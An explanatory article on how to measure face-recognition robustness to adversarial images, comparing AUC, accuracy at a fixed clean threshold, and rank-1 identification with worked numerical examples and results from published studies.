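# Measuring the robustness of face recognition to adversarial images: AUC, accuracy at a fixed threshold, and rank-1 identification

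## How face recognition scores images, and what an adversarial image changes

Face recognition automatically compares photographs of faces, either to check that somebody is who they claim to be or to identify an unknown person. People use it to unlock phones and approve payments, and governments use it at borders and in surveillance. Most current systems use deep neural networks, which can misjudge who is in a photograph if somebody alters it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial image. Researchers have published many ways of making such images, and they report the damage using several measures, which can give very different impressions of how bad it is. All of these measures are calculated from similarity scores.

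### From a photograph to a score

A face recognition system processes a photograph before comparing it with another. Du, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition*, divide the process into detection, alignment and representation. Detection finds the face in the picture and puts a box around it. Alignment turns and scales the face into a standard position, usually using a few landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and crops it to a fixed size. In the representation step, a neural network computes a list of numbers from the cropped face.

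The front end is everything that happens to an image before it reaches the network, and it can affect accuracy considerably. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that the FaceNet network scored 98.87% on a standard test of face pairs when its developers only cropped each picture to its centre, and 99.63% when they also aligned the faces. Alignment removed about two thirds of the remaining errors without a change in the kind of network.

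The list of numbers is called an embedding. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls it a "template" or "feature vector". A single number in the list need not correspond to a recognizable feature, such as the width of the nose. The whole list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, and the network compares faces by the directions of their arrows. Developers train the network on labelled photographs so that arrows for the same person point in nearly the same direction and arrows for different people point in different directions (Hussain, Huster and colleagues, *ReFace*, 2022). The network can then compare people who were not in its training photographs.

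The similarity score of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. To get it, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the toy embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their score is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

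Some works use a distance instead, where a small value means that two faces are alike. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of how well face-recognition models withstand attack, uses the squared distance between embeddings of length 1. This distance always equals 2 − 2s, so a result stated in one form converts exactly to the other. In the toy case, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.8.

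### One pair or a whole gallery

Verification means deciding whether two images show the same person. The system computes one score and compares it with a threshold: at or above the threshold it accepts the pair as a match, and below it rejects the pair. A genuine pair consists of two images of the same person, an impostor pair of images of two different people. So there are two ways to go wrong, and two rates describe how the system does at a threshold t:

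- the true match rate (TMR) is the share of genuine pairs that score t or more;
- the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score t or more.

In a small test, Hussain and colleagues gave Microsoft's commercial Azure face service 500 genuine and 500 impostor pairs of unaltered photographs, using its default threshold. The service accepted 83.0% of the genuine pairs, a TMR of 83%. It classified 91.0% of all 1,000 pairs correctly, which implies that it wrongly accepted 5 of the 500 impostor pairs, an FMR of 1%. A lower threshold could have raised both rates but not lowered either. Moving the threshold to improve one rate therefore risks worsening the other, so either rate alone is not very informative.

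Many papers call FMR the "false accept rate", an older term that can mislead. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters ISO standard update coming* points out that a false match leads to a rejection when a person truthfully claims *not* to be in a database.

Thresholds do not carry over from one network to another. Yang and colleagues found the best threshold for each of 15 networks on one standard test set. The thresholds ranged from 1.083 to 1.683 in squared distance, which correspond to cosines of about 0.46 and 0.16. A pair with a cosine score of 0.3 would count as the same person under one network and as two people under another. Even with a single network, the right threshold depends on how the images are processed. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) stress that a threshold belongs to a particular distribution of scores, and that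 a different front end produces a different distribution.

Identification starts with one image of an unknown person, the probe, and searches a gallery of enrolled images. The system scores the probe against every gallery image and ranks those images by score. According to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), an operator can usually set the number of top candidates to return and the minimum score for a candidate to appear. The simplest version has no minimum score and takes the top candidate as the answer.

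The standard account of how these tasks fit together comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long tested commercial systems. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* (Grother, Micheals and Phillips, 2003) sets out all the scores in a table, with a row for each gallery image and a column for each probe. If the gallery holds one image for each of 100 people, including the person in the probe, that probe's column contains one genuine score and 99 impostor scores. Verification compares each score separately with the threshold, while identification checks whether the genuine score is the largest in its column. Grother and colleagues computed every result of their test from only these scores and the true identities of the people.

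For impostor pairs, they preferred to use people with no image in the gallery rather than compare enrolled people with each other, partly because that is closer to a real intruder and partly because the two groups might produce different distributions of scores.

Three common measures of an attack each reduce the genuine and impostor scores to a single number, so an attack can change them only by changing the scores. The AUC is the area under the curve of TMR against FMR across all thresholds. Verification accuracy is the share of correct decisions at one threshold, often the equal-error threshold, where the FMR on clean images equals the share of genuine pairs rejected. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the right person ranks first.

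### What an adversarial image is

An adversarial image must stay within a set limit of the original. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a photograph of somebody else, or a blank picture, and claim success. The usual limit caps the change to any single pixel value. Hussain and colleagues allow 0.03 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, or about 8 steps out of the 255 in an ordinary image file. Parlayıcı and colleagues test one standard attack at limits from 8 to 32 steps. The cap applies to each value separately, so an attacker can adjust all 37,632 values in a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels at once. Other work limits the total size of the change instead.

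The pixel limit only approximates what people would notice. Two alterations of the same size can look quite different, and Hussain and colleagues add a separate penalty for visible differences when they train their attack. Still, the limit makes results comparable, and without one it is hard to interpret how much an attack lowers performance.

An attacker may attempt dodging or impersonation. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call "obfuscation", the attacker alters one image of a genuine pair so that the score drops below the threshold and the person is not matched to themselves. In impersonation, the attacker tries to raise the score of an impostor pair above the threshold so that a person is matched to someone else. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as harder in general, which makes sense because the altered image has to match one particular other person, not just fail to match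 the person it shows. An altered photograph can match the chosen victim and still match the person it shows, so successful impersonation does not guarantee successful dodging, as Parlayıcı and colleagues note from earlier work.

"Attack" is a technical term and does not necessarily imply bad intent. Much of the work on dodging presents it as protection for people who post photographs of themselves and do not want companies to index their faces. These people want a low TMR, which is calculated the same way whatever the motive.

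Measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and its parameters, and can work out how each pixel affects the embedding. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the images on a substitute network and tries them on a different one, in the hope that both make similar mistakes. Owners of commercial systems seldom publish their networks, so transfer is usually the more realistic case. A common test, which Parlayıcı and colleagues also use, is to prepare the images on three networks and measure the effect on a fourth.

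### What happens to the scores

In a dodging attack, the attacker changes one image but not the recognition network, the threshold or the other photographs. The network computes a different embedding from the changed image, and its score against the person's other photographs falls. Hussain and colleagues alter one image of the pair when they test verification, and the probe but not the gallery when they test identification.

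Genuine scores can also be low when nobody has deliberately altered the image. The National Academies mention changes in appearance and loss of detail as causes. A system that receives only the score cannot distinguish a deliberate alteration from a bad photograph, and measurement does not require the distinction, because both produce genuine pairs with lower scores.

The attack in *ReFace* is designed to turn the altered image's embedding as far as possible from the original's. With no pixel limit, the ideal result would be an embedding that points in exactly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −1 to the original. Photographs of the same person would then score lower than photographs of strangers. The pixel limit normally stops a transfer attack well short of this, so the genuine scores drop only far enough to overlap with the impostor scores.

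A made-up model with simple numbers will make it possible to compare the measures exactly. Suppose its scores follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor pairs, before and after the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Genuine pairs, clean images | 3.29 | 1 |
| Genuine pairs, attacked images | 1.5 | 1 |

These values are in standard deviations of the scores, so they can exceed 1, unlike raw cosines. If a real network's impostor scores had a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the clean genuine mean would correspond to a cosine of about 0.38 and the attacked genuine mean to 0.20.

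On a graph, the clean model's genuine and impostor scores form two well-separated bell curves. The curves cross midway between their centres, at 1.645, where each is at about a quarter of its peak height. The attack shifts the genuine curve left by 1.79 and leaves the impostor curve where it was. The curves then cross at 0.75, where each is at three quarters of its peak height, so many genuine and impostor scores overlap. The genuine curve is still to the right of the impostor curve, so a typical genuine pair still scores higher than a typical impostor pair. The attack has removed a bit more than half of the gap between them.

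Real scores will be less regular than those in this example. An attack usually hurts some photographs much more than others, which would widen the distribution of genuine scores as well as shift it. Impostor scores are also unlikely to stay exactly the same, because an altered probe has a new embedding, which the system compares with everyone in the gallery. The example also treats all scores as independent, but in a real search a single odd probe can score high against many strangers at once, which matters particularly for rank-1 accuracy. The example is useful for working out how the measures relate to each other, but not for predicting what an attack will do to a real network.

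These differences between the measures also appear in real results. In one of their transfer tests, Hussain and colleagues prepared an attack on one network and tried it on another with a different design. AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.88, accuracy at a threshold fixed on clean images fell from 94.4% to 82.3%, and rank-1 accuracy fell from 78.5% to 43.1%. Judged by AUC alone, the attack would probably seem moderate and the system still usable, but someone using the same network to search a gallery would have lost nearly half of the correct answers.

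## The area under the verification curve when images are attacked

AUC is the only one of the three measures that needs neither a threshold nor a gallery. It summarizes the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

### From a list of scores to an area

Suppose a small test produces these invented cosine scores:

| Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.81, 0.64, 0.52, 0.30 |
| Impostor | 0.58, 0.35, 0.22, 0.10, 0.05 |

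The curve starts with the threshold above every score, where the system accepts nothing and both rates are 0. The threshold is then lowered past one score at a time. Passing a genuine score raises the TMR by 0.25 and moves the curve straight up, while passing an impostor score raises the FMR by 0.2 and moves the curve right. The two highest scores here are genuine, so the curve climbs to a TMR of 0.5 while the FMR is still 0. The next score, 0.58, is an impostor score and moves the curve right to an FMR of 0.2. This continues until the threshold is below 0.05, where the system accepts everything and both rates are 1.

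The AUC is the area under this staircase. Each impostor score adds a strip 0.2 wide, and its height is the TMR at that point. The five heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 4.25 = 0.85. A perfect system would get 1, and a system whose scores were unrelated to identity would get about 0.5.

Counting gives the same answer. The height of a strip is the share of genuine scores that are higher than that impostor score, so adding up the strips amounts to comparing every genuine score with every impostor score. There are 4 × 5 = 20 comparisons, and the genuine score is higher in 17 of them, which is again 0.85. The AUC is therefore the probability that a random genuine pair outscores a random impostor pair, with a tie counting as half. (A search of a two-person gallery makes nearly the same comparison, except that both scores come from one probe.)

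Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the AUC is the probability that a random scan from a patient with disease is rated higher than a random scan from one without, and stressed that this holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. In their example, one reader rated CT scans of 109 patients, 51 with disease and 58 without. The ratings had an AUC of 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032. If the 51 × 58 = 2,958 comparisons between scans had been independent, the standard error would have been only about 0.006, but each scan appears in more than 50 of them. Face tests have the same problem, because a few people's photographs can produce a great many pairs.

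For the bell-shaped scores of the running example, there is a simple formula. Take a random genuine score and subtract a random impostor score. The difference is also bell-shaped. Its mean is the gap between the two means, and its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = √2. The AUC is the probability that the difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(difference of means / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. On clean images, the AUC is Φ(3.29/√2) = Φ(2.33), or about 0.99. After the attack, it is Φ(1.5/√2) = Φ(1.06), or about 0.86. The AUC falls by only 0.13, but the share of comparisons that come out in the wrong order rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7.

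### When all the scores fall together

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.35 from all nine scores in the small test doesn't change their order, so the AUC is still 0.85. But if the system has a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted three of the four genuine pairs before the subtraction and accepts no pairs after it, because the highest score is now 0.46.

An attack could lower similarity scores while roughly preserving their order. If an altered image's embedding gains a large component orthogonal to all the other embeddings, its cosine with every other photograph shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. A high AUC then means that the operator could restore the system by choosing a new threshold for altered images, but in practice the operator usually can't tell which images are altered.

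### False match rates that nobody would use

AUC also gives equal weight to every false match rate between 0 and 1. A phone that unlocked for half of all strangers would be useless, yet false match rates above 0.5 account for half the width of the graph. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) makes this objection with the example of detecting intrusions into computer networks. False alarms are a serious problem there, and if only false positive rates up to 1 in 10,000 matter, 99.99% of the area is irrelevant. A face-recognition system could reject every genuine pair at false match rates up to 1 in 10,000 and still have an AUC of 0.9999.

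One response is to use partial AUC, which *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) defines as the area under the curve between two chosen false positive rates, the lower of which is often 0. Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average TMR within it. In the running example, for false match rates up to 1%, this average falls from about 0.73 on clean images to 0.13 on attacked ones. Random scores would give 0.005, compared with 0.5 for full AUC. The attack lowers full AUC from 0.99 to 0.86, but it removes most of the system's usefulness to anyone who needs a low false match rate.

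Partial AUC requires someone to choose a limit, and *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) finds the measure "somewhat unsatisfying" because that choice is subjective. This seems a smaller problem in face recognition, where an operator has to decide on a tolerable false match rate anyway, although researchers should fix the limit before they see the results. Sampling error is probably a bigger problem. With 1,000 impostor pairs, a partial AUC up to a 1% false match rate depends on only the ten highest impostor scores. The measure can also include parts of the curve where the TMR is too low to be useful. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) therefore sets a minimum true positive rate as well as a maximum false positive rate, and counts only the area that satisfies both.

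*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) rejects all averaging over thresholds, including the area under the ROC curve. It argues that an operator who knows how harmful each kind of error is, and how common impostors are, will use one threshold, so performance at the others is irrelevant. On this view the curve itself is still useful, because its slope shows where that threshold is. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as the benefit of the extra genuine matches outweighs the harm of the extra false ones.

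The criticism of AUC that deals most directly with authentication comes from Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, who call it "inherently flawed" in *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (2019). They constructed several artificial sets of scores in which genuine and impostor scores always overlapped by the same width but in different places. All the AUCs were between 0.84 and 0.88, though the ROC curves were very different. One system could accept some genuine users without accepting any impostors, but another could not. Of the 35 papers they surveyed that proposed authentication systems, only 16 had published an ROC curve. Sugrim and colleagues recommend publishing the curve along with a histogram of the genuine and impostor scores, using raw counts to show how many there were of each. They would still report AUC, mainly so that readers can compare new results with old ones.

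There is still a reasonable case for AUC. People who test an attack on a network often don't know where the network will be used, so they have no reason to choose a particular threshold. AUC also doesn't depend on the mix of genuine and impostor pairs, whereas accuracy can depend on it heavily. In an example from Sugrim and colleagues, the best accuracy of a poor system rose from about 60% to about 90% when the share of authorized users in the test fell from half to a tenth. Accuracy rose because rejecting nearly everybody was now right nine times out of ten. The scoring had not improved, and the ROC curve stayed almost the same.

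A large fall in AUC is good evidence that an attack has made genuine and impostor scores harder to separate, but a small fall is much weaker evidence that the attack is harmless, because a system that uses a fixed threshold or operates at a low false match rate could still fail.

### Values below 0.5

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, so it may seem odd that an attack can push the value lower. It can because the attacker does more than add noise. Suppose that an attack like *ReFace* succeeds completely and turns an embedding a into its opposite, −a. Then its score with any other embedding b is

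s(−a, b) = −(a · b) / (|a| |b|) = −s(a, b)

The cosine changes sign. If this happens to one image in every pair, genuine and impostor alike, each genuine score that used to be higher than an impostor score is now lower. Apart from ties,

attacked AUC = 1 − clean AUC

and a clean AUC of 0.99 becomes 0.01. If only the genuine pairs change, the result is much the same as long as impostor scores are spread evenly around 0, because changing their signs would make no difference to their distribution. Attacks on real networks come close to this limit: with full access to the network, Hussain and colleagues reduced AUC from 0.98 or 0.99 to 0.03 or 0.04.

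Scores with an AUC of 0.03 still contain information about identity, since accepting low scores and rejecting high ones would give an AUC of 0.97. The attack has reversed the order of the scores, which could make it detectable. With the cosines suggested earlier for the running example, fully reversed genuine pairs would average about −0.38, more than four standard deviations below the average for pairs of different people. A system could send pairs with such low scores to a person for checking.

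An attack that stops at an AUC of 0.5 might be harder to deal with than one that reverses the scores completely. If the attacked genuine scores have the same distribution as the impostor scores, the attacked photographs score like those of ordinary strangers, and no threshold can pick them out. The attacker also loses very little by stopping there. At the running example's clean threshold of 1.645, the TMR is 5% when the AUC is 0.5, and complete reversal only lowers it to roughly 0. In a table sorted by AUC, complete reversal would nevertheless appear to be a far stronger attack.

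Even scores with an AUC of 0.5 can contain information that distinguishes genuine pairs from impostor pairs. If half of the genuine scores moved above all the impostor scores and the other half moved below them, the AUC would be 0.5, but a rule with two thresholds could separate the groups perfectly.

### Which pairs contain altered images

In a dodging test, researchers may use altered images in only the genuine pairs or in the impostor pairs too. This choice can change the AUC, or it can leave the AUC the same but greatly change the practical consequences. The following table shows what happens when the scores in the running example are shifted by 1.79 in different ways and the threshold stays at 1.645.

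| Change to the scores | Impostor mean | Genuine mean | AUC | TMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0 | 3.29 | 0.99 | 95% | 5% |
| Genuine scores fall | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 44% | 5% |
| Genuine and impostor scores fall | −1.79 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 44% | 0.03% |
| Impostor scores rise | 1.79 | 3.29 | 0.86 | 95% | 56% |

An attack might lower all of an altered photograph's scores by 1.79, regardless of who is in the other picture. Researchers would then report an AUC of 0.86 if they put altered photographs only in the genuine pairs, but 0.99, the same as for clean images, if they also put them in the impostor pairs. In both cases, the photographs and the network are the same, and the system fails to recognize 56% of genuine pairs.

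Either design can be sensible. Altering only the genuine pairs shows how attacked users compare with the ordinary strangers the system also has to handle. Altering both kinds shows whether the network can still tell who is in an altered photograph. But numbers from the two designs aren't comparable, so a paper needs to specify which it used. Hussain and colleagues do not specify whether they altered images in the impostor pairs.

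Dodging and impersonation can also produce the same AUC, as the rows with 0.86 show, even though dodging makes the system reject most genuine matches and impersonation makes it accept most impostors.

### A defence scored by AUC

*Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) shows what AUC can contribute when the design is clear. It proposes a way of training networks to resist impersonation by people wearing adversarial patterns. The attacker knows the whole network and can change one region of the image without limit. The region is an eyeglass frame covering 2.6% of the image, a square patch covering 2.5% and placed where it does the most damage, or a patch over the eyes covering 10%. The eye patch uses a single pattern for many different attackers. These attacks are digital approximations, as nobody printed and wore the patterns.

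The defence uses a second network to generate faces. Its representation is "disentangled", meaning that it separates a person's identity from everything else in the picture, such as pose and hair. The network can therefore produce an image with one person's identity and another person's pose. Training on such images stops the recognition network from telling people apart by their pose. Arvinte and colleagues also put adversarial patches in random places on the real training photographs. They trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and tested on 27 people who were not in the training data.

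| Network | Clean | Eyeglasses | Square patch | Eye patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed defence | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |
| Same, without adversarial patches in training | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Earlier defence that searches for the worst patch location | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |

Training with patches makes no visible difference on clean images, but against the eyeglasses it raises AUC from 0.590 to 0.868, far too large a gain to put down to chance. The lead over the earlier defence is only 0.014 to 0.025, which is hard to be confident in with 27 people and no standard errors in the table. Two steps in the testing procedure made a larger difference than that lead. Averaging over mirrored copies of the photographs and picking a clear reference picture of the target together raised the proposed network's AUC against eyeglasses from 0.773 to 0.868, with no retraining.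 The competing methods were tested with the same two steps.

In a control, the attacker could only try 1,000 random patterns on the eyeglasses and keep the best. AUC was 0.973, almost the clean value, so covering part of the face was not the main reason attacks lowered AUC.

For dodging, Arvinte and colleagues reported a detection rate at one threshold instead of an AUC. At a false positive rate of 5%, their network detected 25.2% of the attacks and the earlier defence detected 19.8%. They describe this as a weakness of both methods and attribute it to the attacker no longer having to resemble one specific person.

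## Accuracy at a threshold fixed on clean images

AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working system uses only one, which its operator normally sets before any attacked photographs arrive. Verification accuracy at a clean threshold measures performance in that situation. Researchers choose the threshold on unaltered images, keep it fixed, and count how many pairs the system still judges correctly after an attacker has altered some of the photographs.

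### The equal-error threshold

At some threshold, the share of genuine pairs rejected equals the FMR. Their shared value is the equal error rate (EER), and the threshold that produces it is the equal-error threshold. In a finite test the two rates may never match exactly, so Bengio, Mariéthoz and Keller (2005), in *The Expected Performance Curve*, take the threshold where they are closest:

equal-error threshold = the t that minimizes |FMR(t) − (1 − TMR(t))|

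Here 1 − TMR is the share of genuine pairs rejected. In the small test with four genuine and five impostor scores, any threshold above 0.35 and up to 0.52 rejects one genuine pair (25%) and accepts one impostor pair (20%). No other threshold brings the two rates closer together. The range is this wide only because the test has so few scores.

Bengio and colleagues also use the average of the two error rates, which they call the half total error rate. If a test has equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, accuracy is simply 1 minus this average:

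accuracy = (TMR + 1 − FMR) / 2

In the running example, the equal-error threshold is 1.645, where both error rates are 5%, so clean accuracy is 95%.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Score genuine and impostor pairs of clean validation images.
2. Find the equal-error threshold for those scores and freeze it.
3. Score clean test pairs and calculate accuracy at the frozen threshold.
4. Put the altered images into the test pairs, score them again, and calculate accuracy at the same threshold.

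Hussain and colleagues follow this procedure, with a separate threshold for each network and equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. The validation and test images should preferably show different people, as Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014) recommend in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*. Step 3 is necessary because a threshold from one set of people will rarely give exactly equal error rates on another. Without this step, some of that mismatch would look like damage from the attack.

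After the attack in the running example, the system accepts only 44% of genuine pairs but still rejects 95% of impostor pairs. Accuracy is therefore about 70%.

### Why accuracy stops near 50%

If a dodging attack changes only the genuine pairs, the impostor half of the test is unaffected, so each percentage point of accuracy lost corresponds to a loss of two points of TMR. In the example, accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, but TMR falls by 51 points, and the system now rejects more than half of the genuine pairs that it used to accept.

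A perfect dodging attack would reduce the TMR to 0. Putting that into the formula gives the lowest accuracy that dodging can produce:

accuracy floor = (1 − FMR) / 2

With an FMR of 5%, the floor is 47.5%. An accuracy near 50% therefore means that the system rejects almost every genuine pair. Accuracy can fall slightly below 50% because the system still accepts some impostor pairs. If the attack also lowers impostor scores, these false matches disappear and the floor rises towards 50%.

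Microsoft's Azure service came close to this floor when Hussain and colleagues attacked it. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 50.1%, and its TMR from 83.0% to 2.1%. These figures imply that Azure accepted about 10 of the 500 genuine pairs and about 10 of the 500 impostor pairs. Random guessing would also be about 50% accurate, but would accept around 250 of each.

Hussain and colleagues describe their best attacks as reducing performance "to the level of random guessing or worse". This is fair in that Azure was hardly more likely to accept a genuine pair than an impostor pair, so its decisions contained almost no information about identity. But Azure rejected nearly everyone, whereas a system that guessed would accept half of all strangers. Guessing would be a security disaster on a phone, while rejecting nearly everyone would be an inconvenience, assuming the owner could type in a passcode.

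In the Azure test, false matches rose from 5 to about 10. With the same impostor pairs and the same threshold, the number should not have changed, so the impostor pairs probably included altered photographs too.

The floor depends on the proportion of impostor pairs. If 90% of the pairs were impostors, a perfect dodging attack on the running example would leave accuracy at 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, which could easily be mistaken for robustness. Even with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, different kinds of failure can give the same accuracy. A perfect impersonation attack, which makes the system accept every impostor pair, would also leave it at 47.5%. Reporting TMR and FMR alongside accuracy removes the ambiguity.

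### Choosing the threshold again

Researchers could replace the clean threshold with a new equal-error threshold for the attacked scores. In the running example it would be 0.75, where the attacked genuine curve crosses the impostor curve. Accuracy on attacked pairs would rise from 70% to 77%, but the system would accept 23% of impostors instead of 5%. Because a system usually can't tell which photographs are altered, the new threshold would apply to clean photographs too, and clean accuracy would fall from 95% to 88%.

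Bengio and colleagues give a general argument against choosing thresholds on test data. A real operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the data it will apply to. They compare reading an error rate off a test set's own ROC curve to reporting a model's error on its training data, since both use the same data to fit a parameter and to evaluate the model. They found that choosing thresholds on test data can change which of two models appears better. In a speaker-verification task, one model's ROC curve seemed better throughout, but the other had the lower half total error rate when the thresholds came from separate validation data.

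Their remedy is the expected performance curve, which Bengio and Mariéthoz (2004) introduced for person authentication in an earlier paper also called *The Expected Performance Curve*. The user gives false matches a weight between 0 and 1 and false rejections the remaining weight. For each weight, the user finds the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, then plots the resulting error on the test data. Equal weights give one point on the curve, and the other points show the error when one kind of mistake matters more. Plotting the curve for clean and for attacked test images, with the same thresholds, would show how much an attack raises the error for operators who weight the two mistakes differently.

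Bengio and colleagues say that real conditions often differ from those in which a system was developed, and that the evaluation should reflect this. An adversarial image is a deliberate change in conditions, so choosing the threshold again after the attack compensates for part of the damage that the researchers are trying to measure. On large face tests, this is a more important reason to fix the threshold in advance than chance differences between validation and test data. Some of these tests have hundreds of thousands of pairs, and Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing thresholds on the test set does little harm if the set is huge.

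One could reasonably reply that a defender who expects attacks would not keep a threshold set on clean images. Chingovska and colleagues make this argument about spoofing, in which someone presents a fake, such as a photograph or video of the victim, to the camera. They object to two common practices. Some researchers calculate one threshold for ordinary impostors and another for spoofing attacks, although a single system can have only one operating point. Many others set the threshold using ordinary impostors alone, which Chingovska and colleagues call blindness to the danger of spoofing.

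They propose to include expected attacks in the choice of threshold, using a weight ω (omega):

weighted FMR = ω × (share of spoofing attacks accepted) + (1 − ω) × (share of ordinary impostors accepted)

The weight can represent the share of impostors expected to use spoofing. It might be low at a supervised airport gate and higher for a phone that a thief can take home. The operator balances this weighted rate against false rejections on validation data, then measures the result on test data. Pooling all the impostor and spoofing scores would work less well, because the mix would depend on how the dataset was built. If each of 100 people is compared with the other 99, and there is one spoofing attack per genuine photograph, ordinary impostor comparisons outnumber attacks by 99 to 1.

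Chingovska and colleagues do not discuss dodging, but the same idea applies if we weight the genuine pairs instead. Suppose the operator in the running example expects one genuine pair in ten to contain an altered photograph and sets the threshold so that the weighted share of genuine pairs rejected equals the FMR. The middle row of the table shows the result.

| Genuine pairs used to set the threshold | Threshold | TMR, clean | TMR, attacked | FMR | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
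|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.645 | 95% | 44% | 5% | 95% | 70% |
| One in ten attacked | 1.43 | 97% | 53% | 8% | 95% | 73% |
| All attacked | 0.75 | 99% | 77% | 23% | 88% | 77% |

Recalibrating the threshold looks much less useful when attacked images are a realistic minority of the total. It recovers only 3 points of accuracy on attacked images and raises the FMR by half. The 77% in the last row assumes that the operator sets the threshold for attacked images alone.

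A defender who also expects impersonation is worse off, because dodging is a reason to lower the threshold and impersonation is a reason to raise it. If impersonation raised impostor scores in the example by 1.79, the same amount by which dodging lowers genuine scores, attacked impostor pairs would average 1.79 and attacked genuine pairs only 1.5. Lowering the threshold would let in more impersonators and raising it would let more people dodge, so an operator equally worried about both would have no reason to move it.

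The clean threshold is the better default for measuring what an attack does to a system already in use. A recalibrated threshold gives a useful second figure if the aim is to find out how well a prepared defender could do. The attacked images used to set this threshold should be separate from those in the test, and readers need the new FMR and clean accuracy to judge what was given up for the recovered accuracy.

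Changing thresholds has also caused problems in research on face-quality methods, which are meant to predict which photographs are too poor for reliable recognition. Researchers usually test these methods by discarding the photographs with the lowest predicted quality, a few at a time, and measuring how many genuine pairs the system still rejects. At each step they choose a new threshold to keep the FMR on the remaining photographs at a target such as 0.1%. Wani, Babnik and colleagues call this "threshold drift" in *Beyond Error-vs-Discard Characteristic*. When they applied the later thresholds to the full set of photographs, the FMR was as much as 12 times the target for one combination of network and dataset, and less than a tenth of the target for another. Researchers were therefore comparing quality methods at very different operating points.

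Wani and colleagues tried setting the threshold once, on the full test set, and keeping it through all the steps. The ranking of the quality methods stayed largely the same. This suggests that a moving threshold can distort error rates badly without changing which method ranks best, but the distortion still matters when measuring how much an attack has hurt a system.

### Ten-fold tests on attacked photographs

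Recalibration can also happen unintentionally. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used collection of 13,233 photographs, comes with ten sets of pairs, or "folds". According to Kilany and Mahfouz, each fold has 300 genuine and 300 impostor pairs, nobody appears in more than one fold, and the threshold for accuracy comes from cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, the tester uses nine folds to choose a threshold, usually the one that gives the highest accuracy, and applies it to the tenth. The tester repeats this until each fold has been tested once, then averages the results.

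This is sound on clean photographs because the threshold never comes from the pairs being tested. When the test photographs are attacked, however, the nine folds that supply the threshold may also contain attacked images. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) introduced TALFW, a version of LFW attacked by adding faint noise to the original photographs, and specifies that its protocol is exactly the same as LFW's. If testers follow this literally and take all ten folds from TALFW, they choose every threshold on attacked images. The accuracy they report is then closer to the running example's 77% than to its 70%.

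The paper still found a "striking gap" between accuracy on LFW and on TALFW. Choosing the best threshold for attacked images tends to hide damage, so recalibration can't explain that gap. A threshold taken from the original LFW folds would probably have made it wider. Because the two collections use the same pairs, a tester could easily choose the threshold on nine clean folds and apply it to the attacked version of the tenth.

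### Lenient and strict thresholds

Few operators would consider a false match and a false rejection equally bad, as setting the threshold at the equal error rate assumes. At that threshold in the running example, 1 stranger in 20 could unlock the phone. An operator who tolerates only 1 in 10,000 would need a threshold of 3.72. The next table shows how stricter thresholds affect the dodging attack and an impersonation attack that raises impostor scores by the same 1.79.

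| FMR, clean | Threshold | TMR, clean | TMR after dodging | Impostors accepted after impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 95% | 44% | 56% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 83% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 58% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 33% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

At an FMR of 0.01%, the dodging attack reduces the TMR from 33% to 1.3%. The system now rejects 96% of the genuine pairs it accepted before the attack, whereas the same attack gets 53% rejected at the equal-error threshold. The equal-error threshold is more lenient, so a dodger has to lower the score further to be rejected, while an impersonator can be accepted with a lower score. The same impersonation attack gets 56% of impostors accepted at the equal-error threshold and only 2.7% at the strict one. Equal-error results therefore understate how well dodging would work against a strict system and overstate how well impersonation would.

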